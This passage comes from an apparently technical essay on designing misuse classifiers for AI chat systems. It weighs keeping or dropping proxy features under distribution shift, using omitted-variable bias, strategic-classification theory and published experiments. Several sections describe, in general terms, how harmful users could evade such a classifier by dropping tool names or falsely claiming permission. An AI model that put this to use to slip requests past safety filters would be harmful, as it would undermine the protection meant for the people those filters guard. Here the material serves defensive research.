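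| Change in the new data | Error without the proxy | Error with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise in X rises to variance 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Noise in X rises to variance 17 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Mean of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The noise in the proxy has to triple in variance before dropping it is as good as keeping it. When the hidden cause itself shifts, the classifier without the proxy does much worse, because the proxy was its only way of noticing. If β is the proxy's weight in the fitted model, Zuo and Wang show that dropping is better exactly when

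Var(X) − Var(C₂) > (2 + (2 − β)·m²) / β,

where m is the change in the mean of the hidden cause. The right-hand side grows with m, so a shift in the hidden cause always makes the proxy more valuable. The formula applies only to this example, but the contrast is more general. A change in how people express a harmful purpose is a reason to drop a proxy for it, while a change in how many people have that purpose is a reason to keep it.

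Simulations by Góis and colleagues suggest that wrongly keeping a proxy can do much more harm than wrongly dropping one. The classifier that used the spurious feature did far worse than the causal one when users could easily change that feature, and only slightly better when changing it was hard. That favours dropping a proxy if both situations are about equally likely. But the hidden variable in these simulations never shifted, and dropping a stronger proxy would have hurt performance more.

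Magliacane and colleagues also found that how much dropping features helps depends on the size of the shift. Their method looks for a subset of features whose link to the outcome should stay the same, and makes no prediction if it can't find one. On simulated data with large shifts, it made a prediction in 121 of 200 cases, and in those it beat ordinary feature selection. When the new data were very similar to the old, it gave no benefit and seemed to do worse. On real measurements of mice with different genes switched off, it did about as well as ordinary feature selection.

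In two tests on other real data, strict caution raised the error considerably in one and made little difference in the other. In the first, Zuo and Wang predicted bike rentals from four weather features, treating each day as a separate environment. Ordinary least squares with all four features had an error of 35.08. A method that keeps only features with a stable link to the outcome rejected all four, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. Zuo and Wang's own method, which uses summary statistics of each day's weather to choose that day's features, had an error of 33.78. A model that adjusted every weight to the day had a lower error still, 30.37. In the second test, on income data from the US census, all the methods were within 1% of one another.

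Neither dataset involves misuse, and the people in the bike-rental data aren't trying to fool the model. But Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training on all features also frequently beats methods based on stable features. They explain that the stable features often can't be identified from the available data, and that even when they can, they may predict the outcome poorly.

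A worst-case guarantee is therefore enough to decide whether to keep the feature only if the worst case is likely, or so bad that even a small chance of it should determine the choice. Otherwise the developer has to estimate how likely each kind of shift is, as in the 43% calculation.

### How many new labels would settle it

Unlabelled data from the new distribution can help, but not always. In Zuo and Wang's example, extra variation in the hidden cause makes the proxy more useful and extra noise in the proxy makes it less useful, but both have exactly the same effect on the observed features. A developer needs labels or outside knowledge to tell which has happened.

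Kostin and colleagues work out how many new labels are needed to choose between feature sets in linear regression. Suppose a developer has trained two models on plentiful old data, each using different features, and their true errors on the new data differ by Δ. The developer can reliably choose the better model with a number of new labelled examples proportional to 1/Δ, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. Simply picking whichever model does better on the new examples may take a number proportional to 1/Δ². If Δ is 0.01, the two numbers are 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

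This result is somewhat reassuring because large shifts tend to produce large differences between models, which a few labels can reveal. If the difference is too small to detect, choosing the wrong model does little harm, at least until the data change again.

For the invented classifier, the team would need only a modest number of labels. The choice depends only on requests with the content signal, because the two classifiers treat all others alike. About 29% of these requests are harmful, so labelling 175 at random should yield about 50 harmful ones. The share of those 50 that name a tool would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 30% from the break-even point of 53%, but not 50% from 53%. The sample must include requests that the current classifier did not flag. If the team labels only flagged requests, every request in the sample will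 name a tool, and the share will appear to be 100%.

### What deletion leaves behind

A deleted feature can still affect the classifier's predictions through the features that remain. This is called omitted-variable bias, and linear regression shows how it works. Suppose the chance of harm is

a + b_C·C + b_Z·Z,

where C is a feature that the developer keeps and Z is one that they drop. Let g be the slope of Z on C, that is, how much Z tends to rise when C rises by one. A model fitted without Z gives C the coefficient

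b_C + b_Z·g.

The coefficient on C now includes part of the effect of Z, because C partly stands in for Z. If g changes on new data, this coefficient is wrong, even though the developer removed Z and neither b_C nor b_Z has changed.

Suppose malware vocabulary (C) raises the chance of harm by 5 percentage points, and an account with no link to a security company (Z) raises it by 20 points. In the training data, such accounts are 50 points more common among requests with malware vocabulary than among other requests, so g is 0.5. A model without the account feature gives the vocabulary a weight of 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.15. Then several security companies sign up, and g falls to 0.1. The correct weight without the account feature is now 0.07, so the model overstates the effect of the vocabulary by 8 points and flags too many professionals. A model trained with the account feature would still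 have the correct weights.

Dropping the account feature doesn't fully solve the opposite problem either. Suppose g stays at 0.5 but the effect of the account feature falls from 20 points to zero. The right weight for the vocabulary is then 0.05, but the model without the account feature still uses 0.15. Its remaining error is g times the change in b_Z, which is zero only if the two features were uncorrelated.

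In the earlier tool-name example, dropping the proxy worked perfectly because the content signal had the same link to harm before and after the fall. Developers can't assume that will be the case, so after dropping a feature they should test whether the remaining features still predict harm as before, particularly those that correlate with the dropped one.

A model can also lack a useful feature that nobody deleted. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) considers a linear model that lacks an interaction between two stable features. If an unstable feature correlates with the missing interaction, the model gives that feature a weight even though it has no effect of its own. The earlier example of "exploit" together with "my neighbour's router" is such an interaction. A simple linear probe that can't represent the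 combination may rely instead on a phrase that happens to accompany it. In that case, a more flexible model or an explicit feature for the combination may reduce the reliance on the phrase better than deletion would.

Kuang and colleagues instead propose reweighting the training examples until the features are no longer correlated. In the regression above, this would make g zero, and the model would learn b_C alone. They acknowledge that reweighting may reduce accuracy on data that resemble the training set. Their method also assumes that the data contain every stable feature, which is doubtful for misuse because the user's purpose is rarely recorded.

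### Variables nobody recorded

When a variable is missing from the data altogether, a developer can't calculate g, but can still ask how strong the variable would have to be to cause a given amount of damage. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of this for causal estimates. It shows that a judgement about the most the omitted variables could explain is enough to bound the bias.

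*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) extends the theory to language models on new data. The labelled examples come from the old distribution, and the new text is unlabelled. A standard way to estimate a model's loss on the new text is to weight old examples more heavily if they resemble it, then correct the result with a second model that predicts the loss. This works only if the features used for the weighting capture every relevant difference between the old and new data. They may miss a difference that lies outside the text, such as who wrote it, or one that was lost when the text was converted to numbers.

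The error in the estimate is the average product of two gaps. One is how much the missing variables would change the predicted loss for an example, and the other is how much they would change its weight. This leads to a limit on the true loss:

true loss ≤ estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when the recorded features predict the loss | The data |
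| ν | How unequal the weights on the old examples are (1 if all are equal) | The data |
| C_Y² | Share of the remaining variation in loss that the missing variables would explain | Judgement |
| C_D² | Proportional increase in ν² if the weights could also use the missing variables | Judgement |
| ρ | Correlation between the two gaps, ignoring its sign | Judgement |

Lin and colleagues define ρ as the square of this correlation in one formula, but the bound requires the correlation itself.

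Because the three judged quantities are multiplied, a missing variable adds no error to the estimate if any of them is zero. For example, whether a user has permission to test a system may strongly affect the classifier's errors. But if the share of users with permission hasn't changed for any kind of request, C_D is zero and the estimate is still right.

In an invented example, the estimated loss is 0.20, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.2. Knowing about permission would explain 9% of the remaining variation in loss, so C_Y is 0.3, and would raise ν² by 25%, so C_D is 0.5. With ρ at its maximum of 1, the true loss could be as high as 0.20 + 0.054 = 0.254.

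A developer can base these judgements partly on data by hiding a feature that they did record, calculating the three quantities for it, and asking whether the missing variable is likely to be stronger than the hidden one. Lin and colleagues suggest this approach for large language models. In their experiments with smaller models, they instead compared a simple representation of the text with a richer one and treated the difference as the missing information.

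They first tested how well the standard estimate predicts GPT-4.1's performance on altered versions of competition mathematics problems. It overestimated performance when the changes were superficial, and did so by more when they altered the logic of the problem. Most of the simpler language models they used to compare the problem sets barely distinguished the originals from the versions with altered logic, so they gave a ν² close to 1. A value near 1 can therefore mean either that little has changed or that the representation doesn't capture the change.

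Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the upper limit instead of the standard estimate. They used Amazon reviews with artificial labels determined by ten features, and hid some of those features so that they knew the true strength of the missing variables. The stronger the missing variables were, the more the new method improved on the standard one.

On real data, the right amount of caution was harder to find. In one test, a model trained on sentences written to be positive was tested on sentences written to be negative. It performed best when the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D was about 0.8. In another test, closer to misuse detection, a hate speech classifier trained on Reddit comments was tested on the social network Gab, and the best value was about 0.06. In both tests, performance fell when the assumed value rose further, so too much pessimism about missing variables did harm.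 The best values differed by a factor of more than ten, and Lin and colleagues could identify them only because they had labels from the new data.

The method also assumes that a request with the same text and the same missing variables is as likely to be harmful as before, so it does not cover a new policy that changes which requests count as harmful. If the assumption holds, a developer could calculate an upper limit on the loss for the classifier with the proxy and for the one without it, using benchmarked values for each. If one version has both a lower estimated loss and a lower upper limit, the choice is fairly easy. If the version with the proxy has the lower estimate but the higher upper limit, labelling a small sample of new requests would probably be more useful than refining the assumptions further.

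## Features that users can change on purpose

The calculations so far assumed that shift comes from outside the classifier. A classifier can also cause shift, because people who know or guess which features it flags have a reason to change them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by how many books their parents own. The number of books predicts success at school, but parents who learn how the school selects can buy books that nobody will read.

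This kind of shift depends on whether the developer chooses to use the feature. When no classifier uses a feature, nobody gains by changing it, so its link to harm can look stable in all pre-release data, including data from held-out sources. The link may weaken only when a classifier starts using the feature, and it may recover when the classifier stops.

### When changing a feature pays

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game. The developer publishes a classifier, and each user then decides whether to change their features before being classified. Users who would otherwise get an unfavourable decision make the least costly change that reverses it, if it costs less than a favourable decision is worth to them. Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against the user's original features, so changing them does not change the correct decision.

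For a misuse classifier, a favourable decision lets the request through. The classifier in the earlier example flags a request only if it has both the content signal and the name of an attack tool. It flags 5,600 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones a month. If all these users can easily leave out the name, the classifier flags nothing, and its monthly cost rises from 22,990 to 50,000. The monthly cost of the classifier without the proxy stays at 29,800.

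For each proxy, the developer should therefore ask what a harmful user would lose by giving it up, and what a harmless user would lose. In this table, "a little" means less than getting the request through is worth to that user:

| | Harmless users would lose a little | Harmless users would lose a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful users would lose a little | Both groups give it up, and it carries little information | Only harmful users give it up, and the link can reverse |
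| Harmful users would lose a lot | Only harmless users give it up, and the link gets stronger | Both groups keep it, and the link holds |

Anyone can easily change their punctuation. Professional vocabulary may be hard for a security engineer to avoid, so if attackers can manage with plain language, the vocabulary could become a sign of a harmless request. Asking a child to keep a secret is the opposite case, because an abuser may depend on it, while a sibling planning a surprise can explain the surprise instead.

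The table assumes that both groups know what the classifier uses. Most harmless users probably don't, and they have less reason than misusers to find out. So a feature that anyone could remove from their requests may in practice disappear only from harmful ones.

### Estimating the cost

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Most changes to a review are technically easy, so they based the cost of changing each feature on the revenue a spammer would lose. Deleting a web address makes spam worth much less, so they made it ten times as costly as changing the number of words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their cost estimates were well off. However, they calculated the spammers' responses from the model, so the experiment does not show what real spammers would do.

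In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) directly measured how hard it was for people to change different phone habits, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They paid participants to change how they used their phones. Participants changed their outgoing calls and texts more readily than their incoming ones, and the average length of their calls more readily than how much that length varied. Björkegren and colleagues then offered rewards to people whom an algorithm classified as, for example, high earners. A model that accounted for how hard each habit was to change classified people more accurately than standard models did.

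They argue that the usual choice to keep or drop a feature amounts to assuming that changing it is either impossible or effortless, when most behaviour can be changed with some effort. A misuse team can't pay attackers to take part in an experiment, but it could ask experts whether a harmful request would still serve its purpose without the feature.

Even when a developer knows how difficult each feature is for users to change, finding the best classifier can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for simple cost functions, but prove that for general ones even approximating the best accuracy is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to classifiers that are only locally optimal. A developer can probably use no more than a rough ranking of features by how difficult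 they are to change.

### Why refitting settles on too much weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight to give a feature that people can manipulate. In their model, the value that the developer observes is

x = t + m·β·g,

where t is the trait the developer wants to predict, g is the person's ability to game the feature, m is how easy the feature is to manipulate, and β is the weight the developer gives it. More weight leads to more gaming. If t and g are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction βx has a mean squared error of

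(1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

Frankel and Kartik illustrate their result with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6. Setting m² to 0.875 reproduces these weights and gives the following errors:

| How the developer chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits it to data from before release | 1 | 0.88 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Minimises the error after gaming | 0.6 | 0.27 |
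| Drops the feature | 0 | 1.00 |

Repeated refitting gets most of the benefit but settles on too high a weight, because each refit treats the current amount of gaming as fixed. A developer who chooses a weight of 0.6 has to keep it there even though refitting on new data will give about 0.75. The refitted weight is higher only because the lower weight has reduced the gaming.

Gaming in this model leaves the underlying trait unchanged, as it does in much of misuse detection. But the model makes dropping a feature look worse than it often is, because it uses a continuous score, where a small weight gives people little reason to game the feature. With a yes-or-no decision, people have reason to change any feature that would tip the decision, however small its weight.

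### When changing a feature changes the outcome

Góis and colleagues study users whose actions can change the true outcome as well as the model's prediction. In their loan example, income affects whether an applicant repays. Education predicts repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status, which the bank can't observe. Applicants who raise their income therefore become more likely to repay, while gaining a qualification improves only the bank's prediction. Each applicant has a budget, the most they will spend to turn a refusal into an approval.

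Their Theorem 4.6 states that if the budget is large enough, some classifier that ignores the spurious features makes no errors after applicants adapt. It assumes that the causal features and the hidden variable fully determine the outcome, and that the hidden variable matters only in a limited region. It also assumes that applicants can leave that region at a limited cost, and that improving a causal feature never makes the outcome worse.

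To see how the proof works, suppose high-status applicants repay if they earn at least 40,000, and all others repay if they earn at least 50,000. The bank ignores education and requires 50,000. If everyone is willing to raise their income by up to 10,000, all applicants earning between 40,000 and 50,000 reach the requirement, get the loan and repay it. Those who still fall short would have defaulted. Willingness to raise income by more than 10,000 does no harm, because anyone who reaches 50,000 will repay.

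Góis and colleagues checked this in a simulation with one causal and one spurious feature. For each budget, they searched for the linear classifier that made the fewest errors after users adapted. As the budget grew, the best classifier put less weight on the spurious feature, and eventually none. They also tested classifiers on budgets other than the one they were tuned for. When the budget was larger than expected, the classifier that used the spurious feature made more errors, while the causal one remained the best.

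### What carries over to misuse

Now suppose that applicants can claim a higher income but can't actually raise it, and that false claims cost as much as real raises did. With a budget of 10,000, everyone who earns at least 40,000 gets a loan, including people who will default. With a budget of 30,000, everyone who earns at least 20,000 gets one. A larger budget now causes more errors, the opposite of the theorem's result.

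Many features in misuse detection resemble the claimed income. A harmful request is still harmful if the user leaves out a tool's name or falsely claims to have permission. Theorem 4.6 does not apply to such features, because its proof requires that people who adapt actually improve.

The theorem is more relevant to features that are part of the harm. If a user can get a request through only by asking for something that would not help an attack, the new request is harmless. Even then, the assumption about a limited region is hard to meet, because harm can depend on whether the user has permission, which the text doesn't show. A classifier strict enough to exclude every doubtful request would deny honest professionals help they need. The ceiling on a causal classifier's loss also holds only for features whose link to harm stays intact when users change them.

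The weight on the spurious feature probably falls in misuse detection too, though partly for a different reason. In the simulation, the causal feature gains weight partly because people improve by changing it. In misuse detection, weight should move towards features that harmful users can't do without, whether or not those features cause the harm. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, expect the same when outcomes are fixed. Their example is the number of likes on a web page, which may predict quality but deserves little weight because it is easy to inflate. An unexpectedly large budget is also a problem in misuse detection, and Góis and colleagues mention malicious actors as one possible cause.

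If a bank wants applicants to earn at least 50,000 and knows that nobody will exaggerate by more than 10,000, it can guard against false claims by requiring 60,000. But then applicants who really do earn 50,000 have to exaggerate too. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where gaming doesn't change the true outcome, under a broad class of assumptions about how hard features are to change. Any classifier that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also makes a favourable decision harder to get for people who deserve one, and this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. With a misuse classifier, a security professional might similarly have to supply ever more evidence of a legitimate purpose.

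### Where causal structure helps and where it gets in the way

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, compare classifiers that use different kinds of features. If a classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the hidden causes of the outcome, then people adapting to it changes the mix of inputs but not the chance of a good outcome for a given input. This independence is doubtful for misuse, because a person's hidden purpose influences what they ask for.

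If the classifier uses only features that correlate with the outcome without causing it, the problem reduces to the original game with fixed outcomes. When users adapt, both the features and their link to the outcome change. A developer who knows the original data and can predict how users will respond could in principle find the best classifier without new labels. But no classifier can recover a distinction that users have erased from its features, even with more labels. In the earlier example, once nobody names a tool, 8,000 harmful and 19,800 harmless requests have the same recorded features.

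Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested three methods on datasets about card fraud and spam, with simulated responses and outcomes:

| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores adaptation | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects adaptation but assumes fixed outcomes | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Expects adaptation and changed outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

Causal structure helped in the fraud data, where the third method encouraged people to move to where their outcomes were better, and about 12% of them went from a bad outcome to a good one. We can't expect a misuse classifier to get this gain from features that are only effects of intent.

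In the spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one causal feature beneficial within the range of the training data and damaging beyond it. The second method relied on this feature and pushed 7.2% of cases from a good outcome to a bad one. Its accuracy under its own assumptions was 91.2%, about seven points above its actual accuracy. A feature that causes the outcome can therefore still be unsafe to use, because adaptation may take it outside the range that the developer has seen.

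They then gave the third method wrong information about which features were causal. Accuracy fell slowly as the number of mislabelled features rose, but discarding the same features made it fall sharply. This is some evidence against dropping a feature just because its causal role is unclear. The evidence is weaker for an ordinary misuse classifier, which doesn't try to predict how users will respond and so lacks the protection this method had.

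### Secrecy about features

Developers often keep the features secret to try to prevent adaptation. Secrecy helped in the Kenyan experiment, where revealing the decision rule reduced performance by 23% on average for standard models and by about 8% for models that accounted for manipulation. But as Hardt and colleagues point out, information about a classifier can leak, and outsiders can often infer its rules from its decisions. A misuse classifier that visibly blocks requests reveals a decision each time, so secrecy is more likely to delay adaptation than to prevent it.

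Secrecy can also increase the developer's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the classifier's error when users respond to their best guess about it, minus its error when they know it. The paper simulates applicants on 20,222 loan records, using a classifier that sets a higher bar to offset expected gaming. Secrecy raised the error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the classifier refused about half of the deserving applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule. People with few social connections were particularly disadvantaged.

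One simulated applicant would have got the loan with her true details. But she had seen mostly refusals among her contacts, drew the wrong conclusion, changed her details and was refused. The students in the cyber defence competition described earlier may have had similar bad luck, since they were refused more often when they honestly said they had permission.

Keeping the features secret can increase a classifier's error when it was designed on the assumption that people will adapt to it and they adapt badly. Most harmless users of a chatbot probably don't adapt at all, so this is not a general argument for publishing the features. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases in which secrecy reduces the error. Still, a user who doesn't know why the classifier flagged a request will find it hard to contest a mistake or tell whether more context would help.

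A developer can reasonably decide which features to disclose by considering how much a user would lose by removing each one from a request. It is fairly safe to explain that a request asked for a working attack on someone else's system, because a user who stops asking for that is asking for something less harmful. Disclosing that the classifier reacts to a tool's name is riskier, because a harmful user can leave out the name and still ask for the same thing. A feature that is useful only while it stays secret may still be worth keeping for a time, but the developer should calculate before release how the classifier would perform if every harmful user removed that feature from their requests.

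## What experiments found when features were removed

Several groups have tested whether missing information or transfer error contributes more to the loss in practice. They removed features, or reduced their effect, and measured how a classifier's errors changed. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in how far the data had changed between training and testing.

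### Subtracting the effect of keywords

The most direct test on a misuse classifier comes from Tasawong and colleagues, who had found that question words were among the top signs of a harmless prompt in WildGuard's training data. They tried to reduce the effect of such words without retraining WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and ran the classifier on the result. They treated its output as an estimate of what the words alone contribute and subtracted a share of it:

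corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

Here f is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. The weight λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with a particular label in the training data, and α sets the overall strength.

Suppose a classifier flags prompts with a raw score above 0. A harmless request to write a villain's speech scores 0.5, its shuffled version scores 2.0, and λ is 0.3. At full strength (α = 1), the corrected score is 0.5 − 0.3 × 2.0 = −0.1, so the classifier no longer flags the request. A harmful prompt that scores 3.0, with the same shuffled score and λ, falls to 2.4 and is still flagged.

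Tasawong and colleagues applied the correction separately to words associated with harm and words associated with safety. These are WildGuard's averages over six benchmarks, in percent. F1 combines recall and precision.

| Strength α | Recall, harm words reduced | Precision | F1 | Recall, safe words reduced | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
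| 0.2 | 93.0 | 70.4 | 80.1 | 94.1 | 68.6 | 79.3 |
| 0.4 | 92.2 | 71.5 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 67.8 | 78.9 |
| 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 | 94.6 | 67.0 | 78.4 |
| 0.8 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 80.8 | 94.8 | 66.1 | 77.9 |
| 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Reducing the effect of harm-associated words prevented false alarms but also caused misses, so some of WildGuard's correct flags had depended on those words. Reducing the effect of safe-associated words lowered F1 at every strength tested. Both kinds of words therefore carried useful information, even on benchmarks where the mix of words differed from the training data.

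Stronger correction added more misses for each false alarm it prevented. The averages work out to 64 misses and about 417 false alarms per 1,000 harmful prompts at α = 0. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 prevents about 26 false alarms and adds 6 misses, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 prevents about 27 and adds 28. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, as in the earlier invented example, even the first step is not quite worthwhile on these benchmarks. It could be worthwhile in real traffic, where harmless requests are far more common, so the same fall in the false positive rate would prevent many more false alarms.

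The table has two problems as a measure of shortcuts. It uses the default threshold of 0.5 throughout, and a higher threshold would also raise precision and lower recall, so the table doesn't show whether the subtraction works better than simply changing the threshold. Shuffling also keeps words such as "bomb", which are evidence of harm in any order, so the subtraction removes some evidence that a developer would want to keep.

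WildGuard also relies on more than keywords. In the XSTest benchmark, 36.2% of the words in the average harmful prompt were safe-associated and only 13.5% were harm-associated. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts, with 98.4% precision.

If keywords were enough to classify most training prompts, training may have taught WildGuard few other signs of harm, and subtracting the keywords can't add them because it leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged. Retraining on data in which the keywords don't predict the label might add them, and Tasawong and colleagues recommend changing the training data and methods instead of subtracting features. Changing the training may not be enough by itself, since Fomin's changes to training barely improved performance on held-out datasets.

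### Retraining without the feature

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, did retrain. One of their experiments used Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They chose 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", and trained one classifier with the terms and another with a neutral token in place of each. Both learned from 500 labelled comments, and the results are averages over 50 runs:

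| | Terms kept | Terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy if each comment contains the worst-case term | 74.9% | 89.0% |
| Largest gap in recall between terms | 70.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Largest gap in accuracy on harmless comments between terms | 20.5 points | 1.8 points |

In the second row, each comment gets the identity term most likely to make the classifier wrong. Removing the terms loses 1.1 points if the comments don't change and gains 14.1 points in this worst case. Removal would give a net gain if more than about 7% of comments had the worst-case term and the rest were unchanged.

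Average accuracy changed little after the removal, but accuracy for particular groups changed a lot. Accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless comments containing it rose by 19. The second classifier was therefore fairer to people who mention being gay but missed much more of the abuse that uses the word. Part of the 40-point fall may not be a real loss, because Khani and Liang found biased labels in the data, such as a comment labelled toxic for stating that a user is gay.

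They also explain why removal can hurt even when the proxy adds no information. Suppose the outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a proxy s equals z₁ + 2z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

- Without the proxy, the model learns 2z₁ and ignores z₂.
- With the proxy, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ and is exactly right.

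The proxy happened to supply the effect of a feature that never varied in training. But if s were z₁ − 2z₂, the training example would look the same and the model would learn 2z₁ − 2z₂, which is worse than ignoring z₂. The effect of removal depends on inputs missing from the training data, so counting how often the proxy occurs with each label can't show whether removing it will help. Khani and Liang prove that removal isn't guaranteed to help even when the proxy is independent of the label.

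This effect should be weaker for a classifier with more training data. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the proxy shrank as the training set grew. A company with a million labelled requests might therefore lose less by removing a redundant proxy than these tests suggest.

Removing one proxy can also increase reliance on another. Khani and Liang trained a model to predict from photos whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings and hair colour as proxies. When they removed hair colour, accuracy under the worst-case change to the earrings fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. The drop is small but in the direction their theory predicts.

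One remedy is to use the classifier with the proxy to label many unlabelled examples, then train a second classifier without the proxy on both the original and new labels. This raised accuracy on the toxic comments from 89.0% to 89.6% and recovered all the accuracy lost on the digits. In the linear case, the second classifier learns to reconstruct the proxy's effect from the remaining features. Changing the proxy itself therefore doesn't affect the second classifier, but a change in how the proxy relates to harm still can.

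### Causal features against all features

The broadest evidence for keeping proxies comes from tables of personal data, not text. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting. They trained models on some groups and tested them on others, using published research to judge which features cause the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes, and obesity and diet as "arguably causal" because diabetes also affects them.

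Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and new groups. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only strictly causal features came last. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Algorithms designed to find stable relationships did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

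These results are strong evidence against dropping every feature that isn't clearly a cause. They are weaker evidence about dropping one suspicious feature, because the strict selection was often extreme, keeping only 5 of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks. But Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. They all lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of the result.

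A claim of permission or a tool's name is an effect of harmful intent, so the closest match in these experiments is a feature that is an effect of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt could identify such features in five tasks. Used alone, these features predicted about as well as a constant prediction on familiar groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on new groups. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks.

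### Methods that favour causal or stable features

Two 2026 papers report better results under shift from methods that favor causal or stable features. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds new features by combining columns of a table. The system first estimates which columns are direct or indirect causes of the outcome, then searches for combinations that improve the validation score, with a larger reward when the improvement comes from likely causes. When the data shifted, a similar system without causal guidance lost up to four times as much performance.

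"Up to" describes the best case, and a model whose accuracy falls less isn't necessarily more accurate. In one of Nastl and Hardt's hospital tasks, the causal model's accuracy fell less than that of the model with all features, but only because it predicted the majority outcome for everyone. CAFE uses its causal estimates as a hint rather than banning features that aren't causes, partly because the estimates may be wrong.

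*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among existing features. It looks for sets with a low value of

average loss + penalty × variance of the loss across environments,

where an environment is a part of the data with its own distribution, such as one source. An invented example shows how much depends on the penalty:

| Feature set | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Average | Variance |
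|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the proxy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| Without the proxy | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

Dropping the proxy is better only if the penalty is above about 2.5. The method selected feature sets that performed better on shifted data than those chosen by standard methods.

However, the variance term can miss a proxy whose meaning changes between environments, because the method trains a separate model for each environment. If a proxy indicates harm in one source and harmlessness in another, each model can learn the right sign, and the loss will be low and steady in both. A single classifier used on both sources would fail. The method also scores whether each feature's link to the outcome stays the same, which may catch some of these cases.

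Neither result contradicts Nastl and Hardt. Both methods give stability some weight but still allow features that aren't causes, and they are compared mainly with other ways of building or selecting features.

### How large the shift was, and in which direction

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looking at the three tasks where causal features had done worst. Many of the features labelled as causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, had the least stable links to the outcome. The links for many non-causal features barely changed, so the full models had plenty of stable non-causal features to use.

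Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise.

Here x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is the strength of the link between r and the outcome. In training, s was 1. The model with all features did better than the causal model when s stayed at 1, but worse when s changed to −1.

Under the formula, if x and r are independent, the full model's extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's to s². The two are equal at s = ½, so the link has to lose more than half its strength before removal helps. With a full reversal (s = −1), the full model's extra error is four times the causal model's.

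*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a more extreme reversal. A classifier can use a shape, which determines the label, or a colour, which matches the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in testing. Alongside the other results, this shows how the effect of removal depends on the shift:

| Test | Features removed | Change in the data | Effect on accuracy |
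|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour simulation | Colour | None | About −14 points |
| Khani and Liang, toxic comments | Identity terms | None | −1.1 points |
| Nastl and Hardt, 16 tasks | All but the causal ones | Real differences between groups | Lower in all 16 tasks |
| Khani and Liang, toxic comments | Identity terms | Worst-case term in every comment | +14.1 points |
| Shape and colour simulation | Colour | Link reversed | About +71 points |

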